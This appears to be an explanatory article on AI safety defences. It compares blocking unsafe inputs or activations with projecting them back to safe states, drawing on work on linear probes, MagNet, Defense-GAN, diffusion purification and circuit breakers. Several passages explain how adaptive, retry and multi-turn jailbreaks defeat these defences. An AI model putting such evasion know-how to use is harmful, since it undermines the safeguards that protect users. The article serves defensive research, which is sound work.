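# Moving AI models back to safe states versus detecting and blocking unsafe ones

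## Two responses to an unsafe state: change it or stop

People sometimes ask large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, for help that developers want the models to refuse, like instructions for making a nerve agent or a script for defrauding pensioners. Training teaches a model to refuse most of these requests, but no training so far has taught one to refuse them all, and people keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get the help anyway. Developers therefore add defences to the trained model. Some examine the text that goes in or comes out, and others examine the numbers the model computes in between.

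When a defence finds something that looks unsafe, it can stop the model by refusing the request or cutting the answer short. This is called blocking, or detect-and-block. The defence can instead use projection, which changes the suspect input or internal state into a nearby one that counts as safe and lets the model continue from there. The term comes from geometry, where it means moving a point to the nearest place inside a region.

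### Text, activations and directions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "So long and thanks for" by assigning "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If it drew "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The model produces answers to questions in the same way, because answers tend to follow questions in its training text. A refusal is also a continuation that training has made likely. A defence can therefore act at every token, and whatever it does to one token affects all the later ones.

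A model turns text into probabilities through a stack of layers, 30 or fewer in some models and 80 or more in others, according to *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). Each layer produces one list of numbers per token, called the activation, hidden state or representation. The list has 3,584 numbers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, two of the models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each layer adds its results to a running sum, so anything added to the sum at one layer carries forward to every later layer. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), this running sum is what makes steering (changing activations while the model runs) possible.

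An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and many properties of text seem to vary along straight lines in that space. Such a line is a direction. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, describe how researchers usually find the one for harm. They collect harmful and harmless prompts, record the model's activation on each, and average the two groups separately. With μ₁ for the harmful average and μ₀ for the harmless one, the direction is

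v = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where the bars mean length, so that v itself has length 1. The direction has two uses. One can measure how far along it an activation lies, or one can push the activation along it, which can make a model answer harmful prompts or refuse harmless ones. Blocking needs only the measurement. Projection needs both.

A direction learned from one type of prompt often fails on another. Karlekar and colleagues give two reasons. The direction may have captured something that merely accompanies harm in the training prompts, or the model may encode harm differently in a blunt request than in the same request wrapped in role-play. Better data can fix the first problem, but if the encoding differs, a single direction misses part of the concept however clean the data is.

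### From a score to an alarm

A probe is a small classifier that reads activations. The common linear kind computes a score

s = w·x + b

that is, it multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight, adds up the results, and adds an offset b. The production system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built at Anthropic passes this score through a function that squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. As Tsatsos notes, the score depends only on the component of x along w. The activation can move any distance at right angles to w and the score will stay exactly where it was.

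A text classifier does the same job using only the text. It is usually a second language model trained to score text for harmfulness. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of them, one for prompts and one for answers as they stream out. A probe reads the model's activations, but the model computes those from the text, so a perfect classifier reading the same text would gain nothing from seeing them too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) states this as a small theorem. Probes are attractive because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and so need little extra compute.

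A probe can misjudge whether a state is unsafe. Tsatsos trained probes on prompts that use alarming words in both harmless and harmful senses, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". On these prompts, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that saw only words and characters. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). On a second set of prompts, the margin was as low as 0.03 for one model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes had partly learned to detect whether a prompt looks harmful.

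A prompt's many tokens produce many activations, which the designer must reduce to one score. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared ways of doing this. A plain average over the prompt did badly on long inputs because the harmless tokens diluted the score of a short dangerous passage. Taking the highest value of a running average, which gives equal weight to each new token's score and the average so far, worked better. For example, if two neighbouring tokens score 1 and all the others score 0, the running average peaks at 0.75 however long the prompt is, while the plain average over 1,000 tokens is 0.002.

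Turning the score into an alarm requires a threshold, which designers usually choose by deciding how many false alarms they will accept. The early versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a threshold that would refuse 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. In one of Gao's experiments, a probe predicted whether an agent, a model that uses software tools, would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUC was high, at 0.92, but with the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. This can happen because AUC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring safe cases. A few of those can push the threshold above nearly all the unsafe cases.

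False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a task involves ten independent checks, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Checks on neighbouring tokens are far from independent, so this calculation overstates the problem for a defence that acts token by token, but false alarms still accumulate under both blocking and projection. Setting a strict threshold also requires many examples. Gao calculates that an operator who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within 5% needs at least 59 independent safe cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.95 to fall below 0.05. For a limit of 0.1%, the same formula gives 2,995.

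### Blocking and projection, formally

Let h be the activation, s(h) its score and t the threshold. Blocking stops the model if s(h) > t and otherwise continues from h. Projection uses a safe set, which contains all the states whose score is at most t or, with several scores, all the states that satisfy every constraint. It continues from h*, the point in the safe set that minimizes the distance ‖h − h*‖. If h is already safe, h* is h and the activation doesn't change. When the safe set is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, there is exactly one nearest point, as eCampusOntario's *Euclidean projection on a set* explains. The same definitions apply to inputs such as images, which are also lists of numbers.

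With a single linear constraint, w·h ≤ t, the safe set is everything on one side of a flat boundary, a half-space. If w has length 1, the nearest safe point to a state that violates the constraint is

h* = h − (w·h − t)w

This is a textbook result; Skaf (2005) gives it for a w of any length, in code written to accompany Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. In an example with two dimensions instead of 4,096, w = (0.6, 0.8), t = 2 and h = (3, 4). The score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, which exceeds the threshold by 3. A blocking defence would stop here. Projection subtracts 3w = (1.8, 2.4) to give h* = (1.2, 1.6), whose score is 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. This is the shortest move that reaches the threshold. Because w has length 1, a step of length d changes the score by at most d, so lowering the score by 3 takes a step of length at least 3, and only a step directly opposite to w does it in exactly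 3.

The state (5, 2.5) also scores 5, and projection takes it to (3.2, 0.1). The two states end up in different places because the formula changes only the component along w. Projection is useful because it preserves whatever else the model was representing and lets it continue writing. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) applies nearly the same formula to a working model, but sets a minimum score instead of a maximum. The correction is zero when the score meets the minimum and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

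Projection, which moves an unsafe state back to a safe one, and blocking both rely on detection and differ only in what they do afterwards. Projection needs a constraint that specifies which states are unsafe, and a function that does so is a detector. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses one learned function throughout, calling it a classifier when it sorts states and a constraint when it controls what the model writes. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) learned a safe set from examples and tested it in two ways: moving unsafe states back inside the set and rejecting the request. Under either strategy, a harmful state that the detector scores as safe gets through, and a harmless state that it scores as unsafe is altered or causes a refusal.

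But projection requires more of its detector than blocking does. Blocking needs w to separate safe states from unsafe ones. Projection also needs the model to behave better when its state is moved against w. The formula guarantees only that the score falls to t. Experiments have to test whether behaviour improves too, and it may not, even if w separates the states well. The nearest safe point also lies exactly on the boundary, so it is the least safe state that the defence accepts.

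Few real systems carry out the strict version. Chen and colleagues measure distance by adding up absolute differences, and approximate the solution in a few steps instead of solving for it exactly. Tran and colleagues constrain how the state moves from one token to the next. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) keeps the activation's length fixed and weights the change by its expected side effects, so the preferred point is no longer the closest one in the ordinary sense. Circuit breakers change the model's weights during training, so there is no separate detector to run afterwards. In some blocking systems, a flag sends the exchange to a slower, better classifier, and only that classifier can trigger a refusal.

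### Four questions to ask of any defence

Given so much variety, the label on a system is a poor guide to what it does. Four questions are more use.

1. What does it read? It may be the prompt, the answer, both together, or the activations at some layer.
2. What triggers it? A threshold on a score is the usual trigger, but some steering methods act on every token regardless, and others have a gate, a detector that decides whether the steering applies.
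3. What does it then do? It may refuse, cut the answer off, call in another classifier, or alter the state and continue. If it alters the state, one also wants to know how far and in which direction.
4. Who can tell? A user who gets a refusal knows that something intervened. A user whose answer came from an altered state sees only an answer. The operator can log either event, but an outside auditor depends on access to the logs or to the model's internals.

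In the half-space example, the defence reads one activation. If the score is above 2, it subtracts the excess along w. Nobody outside the operator's own systems could tell that it had intervened.

### Measuring success and error

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack: if 30 out of 200 do, the rate is 15%. A person or an automated judge has to decide which answers count as harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that differences in judges, prompts and attack conditions make many published comparisons worthless, just as one could not rank two treatments by comparing three-year survival under one with two-year survival under the other. The success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. An attack that works one time in twenty will work at least once in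 ten independent tries about 40% of the time, by the same calculation as for false alarms.

The judge's verdicts need particular scrutiny when a study compares blocking with projection. Some studies use a simple search for stock refusal phrases as the judge. A blocked model reliably produces those phrases. A model that continues from an altered state may write something harmless or garbled that contains no refusal, and the search would count it as a successful attack.

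A false positive is a harmless case that the defence treats as unsafe, such as a chemistry teacher's question about bleach. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. A common example, also used in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), is a model that won't explain how to kill a Python process, which means closing a program. With blocking, false positives and over-refusals are nearly the same thing. With projection, a false positive may instead make the answer slightly worse, which won't show up in a count of refusals.

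Finally, test results depend on what the attacker knew. A static attack takes no account of the defence, as when last year's jailbreaks are run against this year's filter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tailors the attempt to the defence, for instance by rewording a request until the filter lets it through. A universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, is a single strategy that works on most questions in a domain such as biological weapons. Static tests can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In Anthropic's study of low-compute probes, the best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, but the people whose attacks supplied part of the test data did not know about the probes or have access to them. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the probes might compare less well under direct attack, partly because they sit inside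 the model the attacker is trying to manipulate.

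## Tampered images: repair the input or reject it

Both strategies have a longer history with image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. They usually give the attacker a budget ε, the largest allowed distance between the original picture and the altered one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a classifier still gets right under attack. A defender can reject a suspect picture or repair it, and the advantage of repair is that the classifier still returns a label.

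### MagNet did both

Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, started from a common conjecture: natural pictures fill only a thin, curved region (a manifold) in the space of all possible pictures, and adversarial examples lie off it. To estimate where that region is, they trained autoencoders, networks that convert a picture into a simpler internal form and then try to reproduce the picture from it. The autoencoders trained only on normal pictures, so they should copy normal pictures well and strange ones badly. If ae(x) is the copy of a picture x, the reconstruction error

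E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

is a rough measure of how far x lies from the natural pictures.

MagNet uses an autoencoder to make a copy, ae(x), of each input picture x. It rejects x if the reconstruction error E(x), which measures the difference between x and its copy, exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it gives the classifier the copy instead of x, because the copy should lie closer to the natural pictures. Meng and Chen called the copying part the reformer. They set the thresholds using only normal pictures, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each detector could reject at most 0.1% of them. CIFAR-10 needed extra detectors that compare the classifier's outputs on x and ae(x), because some altered pictures have a small reconstruction error but still produce very different outputs once copied.

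On normal pictures, MagNet lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Meng and Chen call both reductions small, but on CIFAR-10 the share of normal pictures that the system mislabelled or rejected rose by two fifths. MagNet performed well against attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence. One such attack cut the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 0%, but with MagNet, the system rejected or correctly labelled 93.7% of the attacked pictures.

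When Meng and Chen varied the strength of this attack, the reformer repaired the slightly altered pictures and the detectors caught the heavily altered ones. Accuracy dipped in between, where the changes were too large to repair reliably but too small to detect reliably. MagNet's accuracy stayed above 80% even there, but an attacker who knows about such a gap can aim for changes of that size.

Meng and Chen also reported that the reformer's accuracy fell to about 0% when the attacker knew which autoencoder it used. They then trained eight autoencoders and picked one at random, which raised accuracy to about 80%. But Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet at least 99% of the time in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), without knowing which autoencoders the defender used. Their changes to the images were on average 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger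 on CIFAR-10 than those needed to fool an unprotected classifier. Rejecting inputs without repairing them worked no better. Carlini and Wagner surveyed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that detection was much harder than the field had believed. Many of the detectors missed adversarial examples even when the attacker had not tried to evade detection.

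### Defense-GAN: one distance for both jobs

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, described their repair step outright as a projection. A generative adversarial network (GAN) contains a generator G, which turns a short list of random numbers z into a picture. Training on clean pictures teaches it to produce pictures that resemble them, so the set of everything G can produce serves as the safe set. Given a suspect picture x, Defense-GAN looks for the list z* that minimizes

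‖G(z) − x‖²

and passes G(z*) to the classifier in place of x.

This set isn't convex, and no formula gives its nearest point. Samangouei and colleagues approximated that point, typically by taking 200 small downhill steps from each of ten random starting lists. Adding more starts helped a great deal, since different starts end in different places. Taking more steps also helped at first, but after too many, accuracy on attacked pictures fell again because the reconstruction had begun to copy the tampering too.

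The distance remaining at the end of the search, ‖G(z*) − x‖², can also be used to detect tampering. Samangouei and colleagues proposed rejecting any picture for which it exceeds a threshold, so one search produces both a repaired picture and a score for blocking. Much as in MagNet, detection worked better on larger changes and repair worked better on smaller ones. Very small changes were hard to detect without many false alarms, but in one MNIST test, accuracy after repair was 98.6% for the smallest allowed change and 93.1% for the largest.

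This approach did badly in later adaptive tests too. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) attacked a purifier that searches a GAN's outputs in much the same way. Under attack, accuracy at spotting eyeglasses in photographs of faces was 10.8%.

### Diffusion purification and its shrinking numbers

Nie and colleagues replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their method, DiffPure, first adds noise to the suspect picture, giving

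√α · x + √(1 − α) · n

where n is random noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier sees what comes out. Tampering is faint, so the noise should drown it well before it drowns the outline of a horse or a lorry. Too little noise leaves the tampering in place. Too much, and the model may restore a clean picture of something else.

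DiffPure's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.64% on attacked images (robust accuracy) and 89.02% on clean ones. The best competing method with the same classifier design and no extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. It used adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on attacked images. DiffPure needed no retraining of the classifier and no knowledge of the attack.

Stronger tests then cut the figure to 46.84% in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) and 45.83% in *ADBM* (2024). Much of the remaining robustness depended on chance. DiffPure draws fresh noise for every picture, so an attacker prepares for one draw and then faces another. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers and concluded that such purifiers mostly evade attacks and do little to remove them.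 When *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) fixed the random numbers in the same way, robust accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10, and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs.

Liu and Wei interpret their result as showing that the defence offers real protection, though far less than the early papers reported. Real attackers don't know the random numbers in advance, so 23.7% probably understates how well the defence does against a single attempt. But they can also resubmit the same picture until they get a favourable draw. *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), accounts for these retries and finds that the defence collapses. The remaining protection therefore depends heavily on whether the operator can limit retries.

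Liu and Wei also found that purification doesn't restore the original picture. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attacked pictures were an average distance of 1.08 from the originals, while the purified ones were 3.64 away and also looked less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. Carlini and Wagner had seen the same problem years earlier with APE-GAN, another GAN-based repair method, which increased the distance from 4.3 to 5.8. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise finds that purifiers mostly smooth or redirect the tampering and seldom reverse it.

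The limited protection that diffusion purifiers give seems to come from compression. Liu and Wei found that, with the random numbers fixed, a cloud of pictures around an original shrinks from a radius of about 1.00 to 0.24 when it passes through the diffusion model. The whole cloud also moves, but because it is smaller, less of it straddles a boundary between classes. Robust accuracy was 0.1% at settings where the cloud kept 55% of its size and 35.3% where it kept 20%. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes diffusion purifiers as projecting pictures back onto the natural ones, which is a fair account of the aim but a misleading account of what happens to a given picture.

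Purification is also slow. Nie and colleagues ruled DiffPure out for real-time use, and *Keep It Real* still lists the amount of computation required as a major drawback. Repairs that need less computation have worked poorly against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested several on images of web-shop pages like those an AI shopping agent reads. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker didn't know about the repair and 8.3% when the attacker did. With another simple transformation, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but drops that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

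### A robust detector is already a robust repairer

By 2021, researchers had broken many repair methods and many detectors, but most still thought detection was the easier task. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to image changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to changes half that size, if computing time is ignored.

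Let x be an original picture and y its correct label. A detector D either returns a label or rejects. It is robust on x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every picture within ε of x, either returns y or rejects. A classifier cannot reject, so it is robust at ε/2 only if it returns y for every picture within ε/2 of x. The theorem states that anyone with D can build a classifier C that is robust at ε/2 wherever D is robust at ε. If D gets a share α of clean pictures wrong (counting rejections) and is not robust at ε on a share β, then C errs on at most α of clean pictures and at most β of pictures attacked within ε/2.

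C works as follows.

1. Run D on x̂. If D returns a label, return the same label.
2. If D rejects x̂, search the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D accepts, and return D's label for it.
3. If no such picture exists, return a label at random.

Suppose D is robust on x and the attacker has moved the picture by at most ε/2. If D accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, since x is itself within ε/2 of x̂ and D accepts x. The search may of course find some other picture x′. Write d for distance. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

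d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ also lies within ε of x, where D never returns a wrong label. D accepted x′, and therefore its label is y.

A one-dimensional example shows where the factor of two comes from. If the original is at 0, ε is 8, and the attacker moves the picture to 4, a search with radius 4 covers everything from 0 to 8, where D is reliable. If the attacker moves it to 5 instead, the search needs a radius of 5 to be sure of including the original, so it extends to 10, where D may be wrong. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

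Step 2 is a projection onto the region that D accepts. It can use any accepted picture within ε/2, including the nearest, which the strict definition selects. In principle, then, a robust detector can be turned into a repair method that is robust at half the distance. The proof guarantees only that the label is correct. It allows x′ to lie farther from the original than x̂ did, so a repair can fail to restore the picture, as diffusion purification does, and still produce the correct label.

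Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects a picture whenever some other picture within ε/2 of it gets a different label. This also rejects clean pictures that lie close to one the classifier mislabels, so the detector's accuracy on clean pictures can drop to the classifier's accuracy under attack.

Nobody can run step 2 as written. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and trying just two values for each would mean 2³⁰⁷² candidates. A shortcut would exist if D were a simple convex function, but D is normally a neural network. A downhill search like Defense-GAN's might find an accepted picture, but it could also get stuck even when one exists, so the guarantee doesn't hold for an incomplete search like this.

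Tramèr used the theorem to check whether the robustness claimed for published detectors was plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9. If that were right, a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45 would exist, but the best known classifier reached only 30%. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any known. Tramèr doubts that the slow classifiers' extra computing explains the gap, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data, not computing, limits robustness, and the construction uses no extra data. More likely, most of the detectors had never been tested against attacks designed for them. Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the theorem closely, with robust accuracy of 39% for a classifier at a budget of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

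### Where the argument stops short of language

The proof works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr points out that it doesn't cover some attacks on images, such as a sticker placed over part of a scene, because the usual measure of a sticker's size doesn't obey the inequality. For text, the number of changed words does obey it, but that number doesn't limit the attacker. A jailbreak can reword an entire request or hide it in pages of role-play, so no small ε covers the inputs that matter.

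The proof also requires every input within ε of the original to have the same correct label. A picture of a horse still shows a horse after a few pixels change. But the questions about killing a Python process and killing a person differ by only two words and call for opposite responses. A harmful request also has no innocent original for the search to recover, because its sender meant it as written. The nearest prompt that a detector accepts may well be a different question.

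Activations are easier in one respect, because we can measure how far apart they are with an ordinary distance. But a distance alone doesn't show that all the states near a given one call for the same behaviour. Without that, there is no proof that a good detector can be turned into a good repair.

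## Circuit breakers: changing harmful representations by training

The best-known defence that acts on a language model's internal states changes them through training, rather than searching for the nearest safe one. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained the model so that the activations behind harmful text become useless for producing it. They started from a weakness in refusal training, which teaches a model to enter a refusing state when it reads a harmful request. The states that would produce the harmful answer remain, and an attacker who gets past the refusal can still reach them. Zou and colleagues call the family of methods that disrupt those states circuit-breaking. The main one is representation rerouting (RR).

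### How representation rerouting works

The training uses two datasets. For the circuit-breaker set, Zou and colleagues had a language model without safety training write short harmful requests and harmful answers to them. They removed any that closely resembled the requests in HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests and attacks they planned to test on. The retain set contains text on which the model should behave as before. It is mostly ordinary instructional conversation but also includes XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

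When a model that already refuses well, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads a harmful request, it may enter a refusing state, and rerouting that state would damage the refusal. Zou and colleagues therefore added refusals to the retain set. They also deleted the requests from the circuit-breaker set and kept only the answers, so that the recorded states would belong to harmful text. This second change cut average attack success from 5.8% to 2.5% in a test with six attacks. Leaving the refusals out of the retain set cut it further, to 0.6%, but made the model less capable.

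Training starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other receives low-rank adapters, which are small additions to its weight matrices. Fully retraining a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts 16.8 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter instead adds the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many. Zou and colleagues put adapters in layers 0 to 20 and compared the two copies' activations at layers 10 and 20.

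1. Draw a batch of examples from each dataset.
2. Run both copies on both batches and record their activations.
3. Compute a rerouting loss on the circuit-breaker batch and a retain loss on the other.
4. Adjust the adapters to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses.

Let h be the frozen copy's activation and h′ the adapted copy's activation on the same text. The rerouting loss is

L_s = ReLU( h·h′ / (‖h‖ ‖h′‖) )

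The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two activations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so the training gains nothing by turning h′ past a right angle. The retain loss is the ordinary distance between the two copies' activations on harmless text:

L_r = ‖h − h′‖

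Suppose the frozen copy's activation on some harmful text is (3, 4) and the adapted copy's is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the cosine and the loss are both (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96. If training changes the adapted activation to (4, −3), the cosine is (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 and the loss is also 0. At (−3, −4) the cosine is −1, but ReLU keeps the loss at 0. If the frozen activation on some harmless text is (1, 2) and the adapted one is (1.3, 2.4), the retain loss is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

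The balance between the losses changes during training. At step t of T, the total is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r

For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The rerouting weight falls from almost 10 to 7.5 at step 75 and 5 at the end, while the retention weight rises from almost 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Early steps therefore mostly disrupt the harmful states, and later steps give more weight to keeping the harmless states where they were. At step 75, the example above gives 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. Training took 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

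### Where the harmful states go

The half-space example of projection also started from (3, 4) and moved the state a distance of 3, to (1.2, 1.6), the nearest point with an acceptable score. The rerouted state (4, −3) has a score of 0 in that example, so it too would count as safe, but it is about 7.1 away from where it started. Rerouting makes large changes by design, since a state at right angles to the original and of the same length is always √2 times that length away. Zou and colleagues also found that the length often rose dramatically once circuit-breaking set in.

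In two dimensions, the states at right angles to (3, 4) form a line, but in 4,096 dimensions, the states at right angles to a given state fill a space of 4,095 dimensions. The rerouting loss is zero everywhere in that space, so training moves a harmful state away from its original direction without specifying a new one. The loss does not favour a refusal or a harmless answer to the same question. Zou and colleagues suggested directing harmful states towards the refusal direction, or towards the token that ends an answer, but left both to future work. They describe a common case in which the model begins a harmful answer and then switches to "meaningless outputs" before it reveals anything useful. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also describes corrupted text as the method's "design target".

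"Projection" is therefore a poor label for rerouting. Rerouting changes the state and lets the model continue, but it has no defined safe set and doesn't search for a nearby safe point. *BarrierSteer* (2026) distinguishes it from steering because the adapter changes the model beforehand, and no separate rule computes a correction for each token. Harmless prompts pass through the same altered weights as harmful ones, and only the retain loss protects them.

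For the user, the effect is closer to blocking, because the harmful answer breaks off and no useful one replaces it. But blocking normally comes with a refusal message, and here the user may get unexplained gibberish. Zou and colleagues proposed adding a probe that recognizes the disruption, stops the model and tells the user why. The system would then use blocking to end an answer that rerouting had spoiled. The disruption is visible in the activations. On one harmful text it began at layer 10 while the model was still reading, and on another only after the model had started to write.

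### The argument for covering outputs

Zou and colleagues argued that defences should target a model's harmful outputs instead of trying to cover every prompt that might elicit them. People can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, and a defence trained on known attacks tends to miss new ones. Harmful outputs are a smaller and better-defined set. If the model passes through the same internal states whenever it writes instructions for a nerve agent, however the request was worded, then disrupting those states should also stop jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

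They added that a language model produces its answer in many steps. An attacker only has to change one output label to fool an image classifier, but has to keep control of a language model until it has written something useful. Each token gives the defence another chance to interrupt. Each token also adds another chance of a false alarm, so a long harmless answer is more likely than a short one to be disrupted by mistake.

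Both arguments depend on the empirical premise that the states behind a harmful answer are recognizable however the attacker obtained it. If an input can make those states resemble the ones behind a harmless answer, covering the outputs is not enough, and extra tokens only give the defence more chances to miss.

### The 2024 results

Zou and colleagues tested text models, a model that also reads images, and a model acting as an agent. MT-Bench grades conversation out of 10, and the Open LLM score averages six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

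| Model and test | Original | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: average attack success | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3-8B: MT-Bench | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-8B: Open LLM | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B: average attack success | 76.7% | 9.8% |
| Mistral-7B: MT-Bench | 7.60 | 7.53 |
| Mistral-7B: Open LLM | 65.4 | 65.4 |
| Image model: compliance with harmful prompts, tampered images | 91.0% | 14.3% |
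| Agent: compliance with harmful requests, forced tool calls | 82% | 14% |

The text averages cover ten conditions, including one with no attack. Rates varied widely across them, from 0% to 23.3% for the protected Mistral model. That model still did far better than R2D2, an earlier Mistral model trained against one particular attack. R2D2 averaged 31.7% and scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench. The small loss of capability was as notable as the protection, though probes trained on the same two datasets came fairly close to matching that protection.

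In the image test, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 32 on a 0 to 255 scale, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. When given a written instruction to avoid harmful answers, the model complied with 12.0% of harmful requests on untampered images and 96.2% under attack. Circuit breakers barely changed the model's scores on two tests of ordinary image understanding. Zou and colleagues say that circuit breakers do not solve the older problem of tampered images that fool classifiers. When an attacker wants a classifier to label a horse as a lorry, neither label is harmful, so there is no harmful state to reroute.

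The agent test used 100 requests for harmful actions, such as emailing someone a fake lottery win. When the agent was not forced to call a tool, compliance fell from 58% to 8%. The agent's score on a standard test of tool use rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

In another experiment, Zou and colleagues divided the training harms into six categories, trained a separate Llama-3 model on each, and tested every model on all six. Protection was strong within the trained category, and in other categories it depended on how similar the tested harms were to the training harms. Training on a broad category such as harmful and illegal activities generalized better than training on cybercrime alone. The Mistral models were less sensitive to the choice of training category. Someone therefore still has to collect examples of every kind of harmful output that matters, even though harmful outputs may well be a smaller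 set than harmful inputs.

### Retests: stronger attacks, longer conversations, harmless prompts

*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) used a stronger test and found that the original evaluation had overstated the robustness of both released models. Models without circuit breakers also failed the stronger test.

The protection doesn't carry over well to conversations with several turns, and Zou and colleagues had claimed it only for single exchanges. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, by Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), reports that 54.2% of automated multi-turn attacks succeeded against the released Llama-3 model with circuit breakers, only slightly below the rate for the original Llama-3. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the 3.8% average from 2024, because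 the harmful goals differed and the automated scorer sometimes disagreed with the team's own definition of success. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore based their closer analysis on five successful attacks that they had carried out and checked by hand.

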